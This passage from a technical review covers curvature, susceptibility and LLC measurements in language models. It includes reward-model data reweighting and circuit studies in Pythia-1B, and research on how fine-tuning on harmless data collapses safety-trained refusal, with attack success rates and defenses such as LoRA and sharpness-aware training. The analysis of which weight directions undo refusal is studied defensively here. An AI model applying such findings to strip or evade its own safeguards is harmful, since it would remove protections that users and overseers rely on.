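Suppose the average loss is the one above, and a harmful prompt with a refusal as its target has the gradient $(1,2)$ along $(u,v)$, while a harmless prompt with a helpful answer as its target has the gradient $(1,-2)$. Worse grammar raises both losses, but a change that makes refusal more likely lowers the harmful prompt's loss and raises the harmless prompt's. The cosine similarity of the gradients is −0.6. The correlation between the losses across the draws is −0.98, because the weights move mostly along $v$.

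The KL loss would not detect this conflict. Its gradient at the trained weights is zero, so the first-order form vanishes. For a quadratic loss, the remaining term is $\tfrac12\mathrm{tr}(F_z\Sigma F_{z'}\Sigma)$, which is never negative. The KL loss therefore shows only whether two losses are sensitive to the same changes, and the loss with fixed targets is needed to tell whether they rise and fall together.

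Adam and colleagues tested the kernel on a two-layer transformer trained on two tasks, addition and division modulo 97, with separate vocabularies. If two tasks depend on separate weights, the covariance between their losses is zero. Across 10,000 inputs, covariances between tasks were close to zero and those within a task were much larger. A single score based on each input's average rise in loss also distinguished the tasks, ranking a random input from one above a random input from the other about 93 percent of the time. But nobody had established that the model used separate weights for the two tasks, and zero covariance does not prove it. Two losses with gradients $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$ depend on the same two weights but are uncorrelated when the draws vary equally along both.

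Adam and colleagues then applied the kernel to Inception-v1, an image classifier, using 10,000 images. Images of related things, such as different breeds of dog, tended to have correlated losses, and the overall pattern resembled the hierarchy of categories in WordNet, a database of English words. They note that the results depend on the localization strength and that correlated losses do not establish a shared cause.

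*Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (Kreer, Wu and colleagues, 2025) used the same covariance to estimate the influence of training data. In Pythia-2.8B, the losses on words and their translations were correlated, as were those on "3" and "three". The method also predicted the results of retraining experiments about as well as the best classical approximations. Those approximations usually treat the Hessian as a set of separate blocks, which introduces an error that more data cannot remove. Sampling avoids this error, but Kreer and colleagues acknowledge that SGLD can introduce others.

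### Using susceptibilities to choose training data

If susceptibilities predict how a change in data affects an observable, researchers can also work backward from the change they want in the observable to the change in data that should produce it. Wang and Murfet call this method patterning in their paper *Patterning* (2026). Their matrix of susceptibilities has a row for each observable and a column for each piece of training data. The matrix's pseudo-inverse gives, to first order, the smallest change in the data weights that should produce the desired effect. In the three-million-weight transformer, this kind of reweighting sped up or delayed the formation of the induction circuit. In a bracket-matching task that two rules could solve perfectly, it changed how often trained models learned each rule.

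The largest test so far involved a reward model, which scores replies so that developers can train another model to produce better ones. Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, trained Google's Gemma 2 9B on 74,508 pairs of preferred and rejected replies. Reward models often favor long or heavily formatted replies. RM-Bench, a benchmark with 1,327 prompts, tests for this with three splits. The correct reply is longer or more formatted than the wrong one on the Easy split, the styles match on the Normal split, and the wrong reply is longer or more formatted on the Hard split. The ordinary reward model preferred the correct reply in 87.6 percent of Easy comparisons, 70.6 percent of Normal ones and 42.4 percent of Hard ones.

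The losses on the three splits served as the observables. Around the trained reward model, the researchers took 400 draws from the localized posterior of the training data and computed the susceptibility of each split's loss to each training pair. This took about 2,000 GPU-hours. They then chose a target that raised the Easy loss and lowered the Hard loss, and gave pair $j$ the weight

$$\rho_j=1+\alpha\,(\hat\chi^{+}d\mu)_j,$$

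where $\hat\chi^{+}$ is the pseudo-inverse of the estimated matrix, $d\mu$ is the target and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change. About 5 percent of the weights came out negative. For those pairs, they swapped the preferred and rejected replies and used the weight without its minus sign. Finally, they trained the reward model again from its original starting point.

Over five training runs, accuracy on the Hard split rose by 14.2 percentage points (standard error 1.2). Accuracy on the Easy split fell by 14.0 points, and the overall score hardly changed. The score on RewardBench 2, a separate benchmark, fell by 1.4 points. A simpler scheme that reweighted pairs only by the difference in length between the two replies raised Hard accuracy by 30 points in a single run, but it lowered Easy accuracy by 41 points and the RewardBench 2 score by 9.4. The susceptibilities therefore carried information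 beyond reply length.

RM-Bench's safety prompts include harmful requests that a model should refuse and harmless ones that only sound alarming, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game. The reweighting affected accuracy on the two types very differently, as the table shows in percentage points.

| Prompts | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| All domains | −14.0 | −1.5 | +14.2 |
| Safety, should be refused | −6.3 | +0.7 | +2.9 |
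| Safety, should be answered | −44.1 | −16.8 | +14.2 |
| Safety, should be answered, after resetting 2,112 pairs | −13.3 | −4.5 | +17.9 |

Accuracy fell from 96.3 to 52.2 percent on the Easy split of the prompts that should be answered, where the correct reply is a long, helpful answer and the wrong one is typically a short refusal. Wang and colleagues found 2,112 similar training pairs, in which the rejected reply was a refusal and the preferred reply was more than twice as long. These pairs had an average weight of 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the whole dataset, and 27 percent of them had their labels swapped, which trained the reward model to prefer the refusal. Pairs with a similar difference in length but no rejected refusal had an average weight of 0.56, so length explained roughly 60 percent of the reduction.

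To test this explanation, the researchers set the weights of these pairs back to 1 and retrained. The 44.1-point fall shrank to 13.3 points, while the overall gain on the Hard split stayed at about 14 points. Less than 3 percent of the training pairs had therefore caused about two-thirds of the fall. Without this correction, a more detailed target, with separate losses for each split in five categories of prompt, limited the fall to 1.7 points. However, it gained only 10.2 points on the Hard split and lost more on RewardBench 2, at 4.3 points.

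This is good evidence that covariances around one trained model can guide changes to its training data. The same data weights also raised Hard accuracy by 16.0 and 13.6 points in two other Gemma models, but by only 2.8 points in Llama 3.1 8B. The evidence for the linear theory is weaker. The product $\alpha\beta$, which sets the size of the predicted change, was about 1, well outside the range where a first-order prediction should hold. The researchers also tuned the target and its strength using results from both benchmarks, so neither benchmark was a fully independent test.

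The study has less bearing on how a chat model refuses, because a reward model only ranks replies and does not write them. The study was also not meant to identify weight directions. Its susceptibilities are covariances between losses, and each one combines the effects of all directions. In the two-direction example, swapping $u$ and $v$ in both losses would leave every such covariance unchanged, even though refusal would then depend on $u$.

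The draws contain some information about directions. With the weights as observables, the susceptibility $-\mathrm{Cov}(\theta,\Delta L)$ is a vector that gives the direction in which the average draw moves as the data mix changes. But there are far too few draws to estimate this vector well. For a linear loss, with $T$ independent draws and $N$ weights scaled so that the draws vary equally in every direction, the estimate's cosine similarity with the true vector is about $\sqrt{T/N}$. This is about 0.0002 for 400 draws and nine billion weights, so the estimated direction would be almost entirely noise. Averaging many prompts' losses would not help, because the error comes from the number of draws. Computing gradients and Fisher eigenvectors at the trained weights avoids this sampling error.

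## Tests on language models with known internal parts

No one has a full account of how a large model refuses, so researchers cannot check an LLC measured on harmful prompts against a known mechanism. They understand some simpler behaviors better, such as copying repeated text and closing brackets. For these, they can find the responsible components by ablation and then test whether the LLC points to the same ones.

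### Induction heads and code

Wang and colleagues developed the restricted LLCs on a two-layer transformer with eight attention heads per layer and no feed-forward blocks. They trained it for about 50,000 steps on part of the Pile, a large public collection of text, and estimated LLCs at checkpoints.

The researchers worked out what each head does without using the LLC. They replaced a head's output with its average over the dataset (mean ablation), then searched 100,000 training samples for the 1,000 tokens whose loss rose most. Two heads in the second layer were induction heads, which predict that repeated text will continue as it did before. In the first layer, two heads attended to the previous token and one to the current token. The other 11 heads mostly handled multigrams, which are common token sequences with or without gaps, such as "prevent ... from".

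When the researchers grouped the heads by the shape of each head's LLC curve over training, the groups matched these types. In the second layer, heads with a higher LLC also tended to memorize more multigrams. The grouping mostly held in three further training runs. However, the researchers chose the number of groups by eye, and eight heads per layer is a small sample.

The result most relevant to harmful prompts came from restricting the data as well. As Wang and colleagues predicted, induction heads had higher LLCs on code, which often repeats names and syntax, and heads for multigrams that are rare in code had lower ones. The two induction heads had nearly equal LLCs on ordinary training text at the end of training, but on code, head 1:6 (layer 1, head 6, counting from zero) had a clearly higher LLC than head 1:7.

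Ablation supported this difference. The tokens whose loss rose most without head 1:6 tended to follow punctuation and special characters, more so than those whose loss rose most without head 1:7. This check relied on reading examples. It would be more direct to compare how much ablating each head raises the loss on code.

The timing of the curves gave a sharper check. On code, the LLC of head 1:6 peaked several thousand training steps after that of head 1:7. Wang and colleagues ablated each head in turn to see when the other started to work. They measured how much lower the loss was at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th, because induction heads help more when there is more earlier text to copy from. The improvement due to each head appeared at about the time its LLC peaked.

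A restricted LLC also led them to a mechanism they had not known about. When they used the simple patterns of a one-layer transformer as the target, the LLC began to fall partway through training for the multigram heads in the first layer but rose for heads in the second. They guessed that the first-layer heads had switched from predicting simple sequences to supplying information to the second layer.

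To test this, they ablated the first-layer multigram heads only in the input to head 1:5, which closes brackets. The ablation raised the loss on nested brackets at the point in training where they had predicted the change of role. By the end of training, it had little effect on brackets without nesting. The hypothesis came from the LLC and a separate intervention then supported it, which is better evidence than the examples from code.

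### Other datasets and other measures

As with the paper abstracts, the whole-model LLC curves for stories, Wikipedia articles and several human languages were close to shifted copies of the original curve. Only the curves for programming languages had a different shape. Such a shift provides little information about which parts of the model a dataset depends on. Harmful prompts are mostly ordinary sentences, so their whole-model LLC curve might also be little more than a shifted copy. The difference between the induction heads appeared only when the researchers restricted both the data and the weights.

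Wang and colleagues also needed checkpoints, because they could not confidently group the heads without seeing how the LLCs changed over training. Many chat models come without checkpoints from their safety training, so a researcher would have only the final LLC for each component.

The tests compared the LLC with three measures of curvature. The trace of the Hessian $H$ is the sum of its eigenvalues. It can be estimated without computing the full matrix, by averaging $v^{\top}Hv$ over random vectors $v$ whose entries are each $+1$ or $-1$. The trace of the Fisher matrix can be estimated the same way. The rank of the Hessian is the number of nonzero eigenvalues, or in practice the number above some threshold.

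| Measure | Data samples | Random vectors | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hessian trace | 100 | 50 | Showed some stages of training and partly separated the types of head |
| Hessian trace on code | 100 | 50 | Noisy and inconclusive |
| Fisher trace, whole model only | 30 | 5 | Similar to the Hessian trace but noisier |
| Hessian rank, whole model only | 3 | 1 | Depended heavily on the threshold and missed known stages |

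Wang and colleagues conclude that the LLC gave the clearest picture of training. The comparison was uneven because the rank estimates used only three data samples, while the LLC used tuned sampler settings. They also report that some earlier runs of the Hessian trace on code were less noisy despite using less compute, so the noise may have come from a fault in the method. The experiment therefore does not show that curvature fails on restricted data.

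At the end of training, ranking the heads by LLC gave a similar order to ranking them by Hessian trace, and nearly the same order as ranking them by resampling ablation, which replaces a head's output with its output on a different input. Because the Hessian trace measures curvature, the LLC estimates may also have mostly reflected curvature.

### A bracket-matching circuit in Pythia-1B

Ji and colleagues tested that possibility in a much larger model, Pythia-1B. They gave it strings of nested brackets, such as "( [ ] )", with up to four bracket types. Wherever the next token was a closing bracket, the model had to predict its type. A simple algorithm solves the task by keeping a list of the open brackets, called a stack, and closing the most recent one first.

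The model predicts closing brackets only moderately well. Its most probable token was the correct closing bracket at 59.5 percent of the 5,475 scored positions. Most of its errors were opening brackets, which are usually legal at those positions too. Among the four closing brackets alone, it ranked the correct one first 86 percent of the time.

The researchers set each component's output to zero in turn to find the responsible ones. They also started from an ablated model and restored components one by one until it recovered 80 percent of its normal preference for the correct bracket. Using further interventions, they assigned roles to 26 of the 144 components. Some encode the current token, some update the stack, and others retrieve the required bracket type or write the answer.

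A test on new strings supported this account. Ji and colleagues found 24 directions in the model's activations that represent the stack and removed them from the outputs of eight early components. Accuracy fell from 61.4 to 14.8 percent. Removing 24 random directions instead left accuracy between 58.4 and 62.6 percent.

They then measured the loss landscape around each of the 144 components at all 154 published training checkpoints, using the KL divergence from the checkpoint's own predictions as the loss. They scaled weight changes to the typical weight size in each matrix, so a radius of $r=0.1$ means random changes of about a tenth of that size.

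### The prediction-preserving region

An LLC estimate is meant to describe the landscape near the trained weights, but a sampler can move so far that the model stops working. Ji and colleagues therefore set explicit limits. A weight setting belongs to their prediction-preserving region if it meets four conditions:

- The average KL divergence from the original predictions is at most 0.02 nats, the unit for natural logarithms.
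- The loss changes by at most 0.1 nats.
- Accuracy changes by at most two percentage points.
- No weight matrix moves by more than half its typical weight size.

The settings halfway and a quarter of the way there must also meet these conditions. The limits on predictions apply both to the closing brackets and to all positions in the strings.

Small random changes to one component usually stay inside the region. The researchers tried 256 random changes at each checkpoint for 33 components. At $r=0.025$, all 256 stayed inside in 99.96 percent of cases. That share fell to 88.5 percent at $r=0.1$ and 18 percent at $r=0.4$.

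SGLD moved much farther. The researchers ran it on five components and on the whole model at four checkpoints, with two chains each.

| SGLD settings | Median displacement, relative to typical weight size | Median KL divergence (nats) | Chains ending inside the region |
|---|---|---|---|
| $n\beta=636$, $\gamma=100$, step size $10^{-5}$ | 2.96 | 1.56 | 0 of 48 |
| $n\beta=636$, $\gamma=100$, step size $10^{-4}$ | 6.88 | 3.20 | 0 of 48 |
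| $n\beta=1.77$, $\gamma$ between 0.012 and 0.1 | 4.76 | 3.28 | 0 of 48 |
| $\gamma=10^6$, step size $10^{-7}$ | 0.08 | 0.00016 | 48 of 48 |

The noise that SGLD adds at every step causes this. With a step size of $10^{-5}$, noise alone moves each weight by about $\sqrt{160\times10^{-5}}=0.04$ over 160 steps, more than the size of a typical weight in this model. Limiting that movement to 5 percent of the typical weight size would take a localization strength of about 700,000, and the loss would then have almost no influence on the draws.

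The value $\gamma=300$ from the earlier Pythia studies would let weights of this size move by about 2.4 times their typical size. The sweep used plain SGLD, so the result may not apply to the preconditioned version that Hitchcock and Hoogland found more reliable.

Estimates from such distant draws can be misleading. In one whole-model run, the average loss on closing brackets rose from 1.38 to 10.56 nats. Guessing uniformly among the model's 50,304 tokens would give 10.83, so the sampled models had lost almost all of their ability. If every checkpoint ends up at about the same high loss, the LLC estimate is roughly a constant minus the checkpoint's original loss. Across training, the whole-model estimates had a correlation of about −0.99 with the original loss. A rising LLC curve may therefore reflect little more than the model's improvement during training.

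This explanation is incomplete. A constant sampled loss fitted the estimates much less well after step 2,000. The SGLD estimates for single components also tracked the model's growing ability to represent the distance back to the last open bracket, with a median correlation of 0.46 after adjusting for loss, weight size and training step. No measure from inside the region did. But the correlation between changes from one checkpoint to the next was only 0.02, so the SGLD estimates did not show when that ability developed.

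### Curvature inside the region

To find out what the LLC adds to curvature, Ji and colleagues separated the two. Let $K(rz)$ be the loss after a step of size $r$ in a random direction $z$. Averaging over $z$ and $-z$ cancels the odd powers of $r$, which leaves

$$\mathbb{E}[K(rz)]\approx Ar^2+Br^4.$$

Here $A$ is half the trace of the Fisher matrix, and the quartic coefficient $B$ describes how the loss departs from a parabola. The LLC estimate is approximately the curvature-only estimate from the quadratic formula plus a correction of $\tau r^4B$, where $\tau=n\beta$.

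One attention head in the eighth layer had $A=0.050$ and $B=0.028$ at the final checkpoint. At $r=0.0125$ and $\tau r^2=10{,}000$, its quartic correction is

$$10{,}000\times0.0125^2\times0.028\approx0.044.$$

At this scale, the curvature-only estimate for a typical component is about 28 percent of $\tau r^2A$, which would be 140 for this head. The correction is therefore about 0.03 percent of the total. Across 33 components at 28 checkpoints, the measured correction had a median of 0.032 percent and was below 0.33 percent in nine cases out of ten.

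The correction matters more for larger steps. At $r=0.4$ and $\tau=1{,}000$, the full estimate for one feed-forward block was 44 percent higher than the estimate from curvature alone. At those settings, however, the draws for the feed-forward blocks had left the prediction-preserving region. At $r=0.05$, the two estimates agreed to within 1.2 percent for all seven components tested.

Inside the region, the Fisher eigenvalues thus almost entirely determine the LLC estimate. At large $\tau r^2$ the estimate is close to a count of stiff directions, and at small $\tau r^2$ it is proportional to their total curvature. Higher-order information hardly affected the local estimates in Pythia-1B, although Wang and colleagues had argued that including it makes the LLC better than the Hessian. Their argument still holds for the exact LLC.

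These are averages over many directions within a single component, so a few directions with no curvature but a steep quartic rise could matter for a particular behavior without noticeably changing the average.

### Agreement with ablation

At the final checkpoint, Ji and colleagues compared each component's LLC estimate with the KL divergence caused by setting that component's output to zero. They used a Metropolis sampler, which accepts or rejects each proposed move so that the draws follow the intended distribution. Rank correlation is 1 when two measures put the components in the same order. It was 0.64 over all 144 components, 0.51 among attention heads, and 0.80 among feed-forward blocks.

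This agreement is fairly good, but it is as much evidence about the Fisher matrix as about the LLC. The sampler settings gave $\tau r^2=10$, and at that value the LLC estimate is nearly proportional to total curvature; its rank correlation with the Fisher trace was 0.997.

The agreement was much weaker for brackets in natural text, where the rank correlation with ablation fell to 0.16, and to $-0.18$ among attention heads. The model was more accurate on this version, at 83.6 percent, but the test had only 177 closing brackets, and the researchers had identified the circuit on artificial strings.

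When the researchers used the same absolute noise for every weight instead of scaling it to each matrix, the correlations rose to 0.86 on artificial strings and 0.56 on natural text. They also changed the overall size of the noise, so it is unclear how much of the increase came from the change in scaling. A study of refusal would need to choose a scaling before looking at the results, or report results for several.

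The estimates also depended on which change in the model's output was measured. For 18 components, the researchers replaced the full KL divergence with one that considered only the relative probabilities of the four closing brackets. The median estimate fell to 68 percent of its former value on artificial strings and to 0.06 percent on natural text, so almost all the sensitivity on natural text involved predictions other than the choice between brackets. The two versions also ranked the components differently, with a rank correlation of 0.81. On harmful prompts, full KL divergence could similarly reflect mostly how refusals are worded rather than whether the model refuses.

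#### Changes during training

The researchers also tested whether a component's curvature and causal effect changed together during training. For each component, they correlated changes in its Fisher trace between neighboring checkpoints with changes in its ablation effect, adjusting for the model's loss, weight size and training step. The median correlation was 0.51, and it was positive for 97 percent of components.

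Most of the 0.51 correlation came from a trend across the whole model. Replacing each component's ablation history with the median history of all components gave a correlation of 0.50, while using the history of a randomly chosen other component gave 0.26. Curvature therefore provides some information about an individual component, but much less than 0.51 suggests.

A component can also become stiffer without any change to its own weights. Ji and colleagues built hybrid models from neighboring checkpoints to see where changes in a component's Fisher trace came from. About 44 percent of the change came from later parts of the network, 35 percent from earlier parts and 21 percent from the component itself. A head that becomes stiffer on harmful prompts during safety training has therefore not necessarily learned to refuse.

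The count of stiff directions at $\tau r^2=10^6$ was more specific to each component. Changes in the count had a median correlation of 0.40 with changes in the component's own ablation effect, and 0.13 with changes in the model-wide median effect. But for the 26 components of the bracket circuit, the correlation with their own effect was only 0.09. As these components became more important, they had a larger effect along directions that the data already constrained. For example, if a direction's curvature quadruples, raising $\tau r^2\mu$ from 100 to 400, its contribution to the LLC estimate rises only from 0.495 to 0.499. Safety training could strengthen refusal in the same way with little effect on the LLC.

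Curvature along the direction that scales a component's output up or down was by far the best predictor. After the same adjustments, its correlation with the ablation effect was 0.98, and 0.97 for changes. Once this curvature was known, the Fisher trace added almost nothing. The result is not very surprising, since setting the output to zero is a longer step in the same direction. Still, it shows that a component's total curvature can be much less informative than its curvature along a well-chosen direction.

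Ji and colleagues also showed how to find what a weight change affects. They sampled weight changes for one late attention head, recorded how the head's output changed, and inserted only part of that output change into the original model. The part along three directions that encode the answer produced 67 percent of the KL divergence that the whole output change did. Parts along 94 random directions produced 3 to 4 percent. The test used eight draws, and the three directions accounted for far less on natural text. This procedure could help separate weight changes that affect the decision to refuse from those that affect the wording of the refusal.

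### Redundant heads

The eight attention heads in Pythia-1B's first layer are an example of redundant components in a real language model. Measuring one component at a time can miss such components. The table shows how much the model's preference for the correct closing bracket over an incorrect one fell, measured as a difference in logits (the scores the model converts into probabilities). The original preference was about 3.5 at both step 32,000 and step 143,000.

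| Training step | Removing all eight heads together | Sum of removing each head alone |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 1.38 | −0.08 |
| 32,000 | 2.80 | 0.08 |
| 64,000 | 2.79 | 0.70 |
| 143,000 | 1.56 | 1.33 |

At step 32,000, removing any one head had little effect because the others could make up for it, but removing all eight eliminated most of the preference. By the end of training, the heads were much less redundant.

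Changes in the sum of the eight Fisher traces had a correlation of 0.71 with changes in the sum of the separate ablation effects, and 0.03 with changes in the joint effect. These figures are not quite comparable, because Ji and colleagues measured the separate effects by KL divergence and the joint effect by the fall in preference. Using the fall in preference for both gives 0.22 and 0.03, with overlapping confidence intervals. The correlations between levels over training differ more clearly, at 0.67 for the summed effects and −0.38 for the joint effect.

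Extending the two-component example $a+b-ab$ to eight heads shows why curvature misses redundancy. Suppose the heads have strengths $a_1,\dots,a_8$, all equal to 0.5, and the network's output is

$$1-(1-a_1)(1-a_2)\cdots(1-a_8).$$

With all eight heads working, the output is 0.996. Setting one head's strength to zero lowers the output by 0.004, so the eight separate effects add up to about 0.03. Setting all eight to zero lowers it by 0.996. Curvature at the trained weights is low for every head because it measures the effect of a small change to one head while the other seven still work.

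Measuring the heads together does not solve this if the weight changes stay small. In the model above, the slope at the trained strengths predicts a fall of only 0.03 even when all eight heads change at once. In Pythia-1B, the joint LLC estimate for the eight heads at the final checkpoint was 3.90, 5.8 percent below the sum of their separate estimates. The theory for quadratic losses requires the joint estimate to be lower than the sum. The joint ablation effect, however, was higher than the sum of the separate ablation effects.

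Higher-order measurements can recover some of the missing information. Ji and colleagues scaled the outputs of two components at once and measured the part of the response that did not appear when either was scaled alone. For 43 pairs connected with the circuit, this weakly predicted the extra effect of ablating both, with a median correlation between 0.14 and 0.16 on three new sets of strings, compared with 0.05 for control pairs. Pairs may also be too small a unit when eight heads share a role.

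Low curvature on harmful prompts is weak evidence that a component is irrelevant to refusal, because the component may belong to a redundant group. Finding such a group would require removing several components together or making larger weight changes.

### From brackets to harmful prompts

If local LLC estimates behave the same way on harmful prompts, a researcher can compute the Fisher matrix on those prompts instead of running SGLD, which also gives the stiff directions. Studies of curvature and refusal would then be relevant even if they don't mention the LLC. However, expecting the same behavior on harmful prompts is an extrapolation from one base model, with no safety training, on an artificial task in which the researchers mostly varied one component at a time.

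The prediction-preserving region also can't show how refusal collapses, because by definition it excludes weight settings where that has happened. With a KL limit of 0.02 nats on the decision to refuse, a model that originally refuses a prompt 99.9 percent of the time must still refuse it at least about 97.6 percent of the time. If the limit applies to the average over many prompts, about 3 percent of them could fall to a 50 percent chance of refusal while the rest stayed the same. Curvature can show which small weight changes begin to weaken refusal, but fine-tuning can move the weights much farther, so refusal has to be measured throughout fine-tuning.

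## Curvature on harmful prompts before and after fine-tuning

Several studies have measured curvature on harmful prompts in safety-trained models. If the Pythia-1B results carry over to these models, these measurements can substitute for a data-restricted LLC. Some studies describe refusal as lying in a sharp part of the loss landscape, and others in a flat part. It is unclear how well either description predicts the damage from later fine-tuning.

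### Safety training and flatness

Guo and colleagues started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, two chat models that already refuse most harmful prompts. They gave each model extra safety training on either 256 or about 10,000 examples. Every resulting model had an attack success rate of zero on HEx-PHI, a benchmark of 330 harmful instructions.

They then compared the empirical Fisher matrices for 100 harmful prompts with those for 100 science questions, which had the correct answers as targets.

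Before fine-tuning, the curvature was more concentrated for refusals than for science answers. The largest eigenvalue made up 0.491 of the sum of the top 64 for refusals and 0.271 for science answers. The top five made up 0.657 for refusals and 0.516 for science answers. The gap was widest near the output, where one layer had shares of 0.718 for refusals and 0.223 for science answers. The number of eigenvalues above a fixed cutoff differed less, at 8 for refusals and 11 for science answers.

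Repetitive wording could produce much of this concentration. Similarly worded refusals tend to have similar gradients, while answers to different science questions have less in common. If 100 gradients have equal length and every pair has the same cosine similarity, shares of 0.491 and 0.271 correspond to similarities of about 0.37 and 0.18.

The extra safety training also reduced the largest curvature eigenvalue for refusals by a factor of about 100 in most layers. Guo and colleagues conclude that safety training makes this part of the landscape flatter and more stable. However, their 100 harmful prompts came from the 10,000-example training set, so the training had already raised the probability of those exact refusals.

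### Why a confident refusal looks flat

As with the two-outcome KL loss, confident refusals have low curvature even if the weights affect them strongly. The empirical Fisher shrinks even faster with confidence. For one prompt with refusal probability $p$ and log-odds $z=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, the Fisher matrix and the empirical Fisher matrix with refusal as the target are

$$F=p(1-p)\,\nabla z\,\nabla z^{\top},\qquad \hat F=(1-p)^2\,\nabla z\,\nabla z^{\top}.$$

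The gradient $\nabla z$ describes how strongly each weight affects the decision. The factor in front depends only on confidence.

| Refusal probability $p$ | Fisher factor $p(1-p)$ | Empirical Fisher factor $(1-p)^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 0.95 | 0.048 | 0.0025 |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.000001 |

Raising the refusal probability from 50 to 95 percent lowers the empirical Fisher by a factor of 100, even if $\nabla z$ does not change. This matches the drop that Guo and colleagues measured.

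Low curvature therefore does not necessarily mean robustness. For example, the log-odds can fall linearly as the weights move along some direction.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal probability | 0.9 | 0.999 |
| Log-odds of refusal | 2.2 | 6.9 |
| Fall in log-odds per unit of distance | 1 | 5 |
| Fisher curvature | 0.09 | 0.025 |
| Empirical Fisher curvature | 0.01 | 0.000025 |
| Distance at which refusal falls to 50 percent | 2.2 | 1.4 |

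Model B looks flatter on both measures, but a smaller weight change undoes its refusal. Confidence offers some protection, since undoing model B's refusal would take a weight change of size 6.9 if its weights affected the log-odds only as strongly as model A's. But as confidence rises, the size of the change needed grows only with the logarithm of the odds, while the curvature factor falls much faster.

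*Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021) tracked a network learning to tell images of airplanes from images of automobiles. Late in training, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian fell because the predictions had become confident, which shrinks the Hessian's $p(1-p)$ factor. Without that factor, the largest eigenvalue kept rising, so the output was becoming more sensitive to the weights even as the loss became flatter.

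The same problem affects elastic weight consolidation, which protects a network's earlier skills by penalizing changes to weights with high Fisher values. Liu and Chang (2026), in *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning*, show that these values are too low when the network is confidently correct, so the method fails to protect weights that matter. They keep the gradients large by reversing the signs of the logits when computing the Fisher values, and report much less forgetting.

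Applying this to refusal is an inference. Guo and colleagues did not separate confidence from sensitivity, so either or both could have caused their hundredfold drop. Computing gradients of the log-odds instead of the log-probability would remove the confidence factor.

### After fine-tuning on harmless examples

Guo and colleagues next fine-tuned the models on 100 harmless, general-purpose examples. Attack success on Llama rose from zero to 85.7 percent for the version trained on 256 safety examples and to 59.6 percent for the version trained on 10,000. The corresponding Qwen versions reached 72.4 and 67.5 percent. A Llama model whose safety training used preference pairs reached 67 percent.

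By comparison, models trained on science questions lost 13.5 points of accuracy (Llama) and 4.7 points (Qwen) after the same fine-tuning.

The curvature changed mainly near the output. In the output matrix of the last layer's feed-forward block, the largest eigenvalue rose 11.2-fold for refusals, compared with 1.2-fold for science answers in the science-trained model. In the middle layers, curvature for refusals fell further. If the last layer had first flattened by a factor of 100, as most layers did, an 11.2-fold rise would still leave it about nine times flatter than in the original chat model.

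Guo and colleagues argue that refusal depends on a few output-side directions, and that fine-tuning disrupts refusal by making these directions sharp again. But the loss of refusals could instead cause the sharpening. Under the formula for the empirical Fisher, a fall in refusal probability from 95 to 83 percent would produce an 11.2-fold rise, again with no change in $\nabla z$.

Lower confidence does not easily explain the whole pattern, though. The factor $(1-p)^2$ is the same for every layer, so lower confidence should have raised curvature in the middle layers too. For science answers, most layers became flatter even though accuracy fell. The gradients themselves must have changed, by different amounts in different layers.

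The researchers also converted the activations after each layer into token scores, as if that layer were the last. In the fine-tuned model, the scores of refusal tokens still rose through the layers, but the scores of compliant tokens rose earlier and ended higher.

Another experiment copied activations from the model before fine-tuning into the fine-tuned one, at the position where the reply begins. Copying the state after the last layer restored 96.9 percent of the original gap between refusal and compliance scores. Only a normalization step and the output matrix come after that point, so a result near 100 percent was almost guaranteed. The result shows that fine-tuning barely changed those final steps. Guo and colleagues take it as evidence that the last layer causes the failure, but the differences in the copied state could have arisen in any earlier layer.

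There is better evidence that fine-tuned models can still recognize harmful requests. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) studied three code-writing models after harmful fine-tuning had made them comply with most harmful requests. Simple classifiers trained on late-layer activations could still separate 300 harmful requests from 300 harmless ones. Given one request of each kind, they would assign the harmful one the higher score more than 97 percent of the time. A model can contain this information without using it to decide whether to refuse.

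Guo and colleagues also restored refusal with few examples. Ten safety examples returned attack success to zero after the 100-example fine-tuning, and 50 did so after fine-tuning on 5,000 examples. Without any change to the weights, starting each reply with a short apology lowered the attack success rate from 85.7 to 34.9 percent in one Llama model and from 59.6 to 2.1 percent in the other. These results fit their view that fine-tuning leaves the knowledge of what to refuse intact. But the safety examples could instead have taught the behavior again, since 256 were enough to bring attack success to zero in the first place.

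### Limits of flatness-based protection

If sharpness causes the collapse, keeping the weights in flat regions should help prevent it. Guo and colleagues tested adaptive sharpness-aware minimization (ASAM), a training method that favors weights whose loss stays low when the weights change slightly. They also tested low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small low-rank addition to them. The table gives results for the models with 10,000 safety examples.

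| Model and method | Attack success after 100 examples (%) | Attack success after 5,000 examples (%) | MMLU score after 5,000 examples (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, ordinary fine-tuning | 59.6 | 67.6 | 27.6 |
| Llama, ASAM | 42.1 | 49.4 | 35.8 |
| Llama, LoRA | 11.0 | 31.2 | 63.2 |
| Qwen, ordinary fine-tuning | 67.5 | 57.6 | 48.5 |
| Qwen, ASAM | 24.5 | 34.2 | 62.8 |
| Qwen, LoRA | 2.5 | 16.7 | 70.5 |

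LoRA and ASAM both reduced the damage, but the protection weakened with more data. ASAM, which is designed to find flat regions, protected refusal less than LoRA did. One likely reason is that ASAM flattens the loss on the fine-tuning data, which can leave the loss on harmful prompts as steep as before.

LoRA's advantage may come from changing the model less and have little to do with sharpness. The Llama model scored 63.1 percent on MMLU before fine-tuning. LoRA left that score almost unchanged, while ordinary fine-tuning more than halved it.

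### How a fine-tuning path could bend toward refusal

Springer and colleagues offer a theory of why harmless fine-tuning reaches the stiff safety directions that random updates would mostly miss. For a random update of length $\eta$, the average loss of safety is about

$$\frac{\eta^2}{2n}\,\mathrm{tr}(F),$$

where $n$ is the number of weights and $F$ is the Fisher matrix on safety data. Suppose a model with eight billion weights has ten safety directions with curvature 100 and no curvature elsewhere. A random step of length 1 then costs about 0.00000006 on average, while the same step along one of the ten costs 50.

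Fine-tuning follows the gradient of its own loss, so its path is not random. Let $g$ be that gradient at the starting weights and $H$ the Hessian of the fine-tuning loss there. Springer and colleagues state three conditions, which they call the Alignment Instability Condition:

- **Low-rank sensitivity.** A few leading eigenvectors of $F$ contain almost all the safety curvature.
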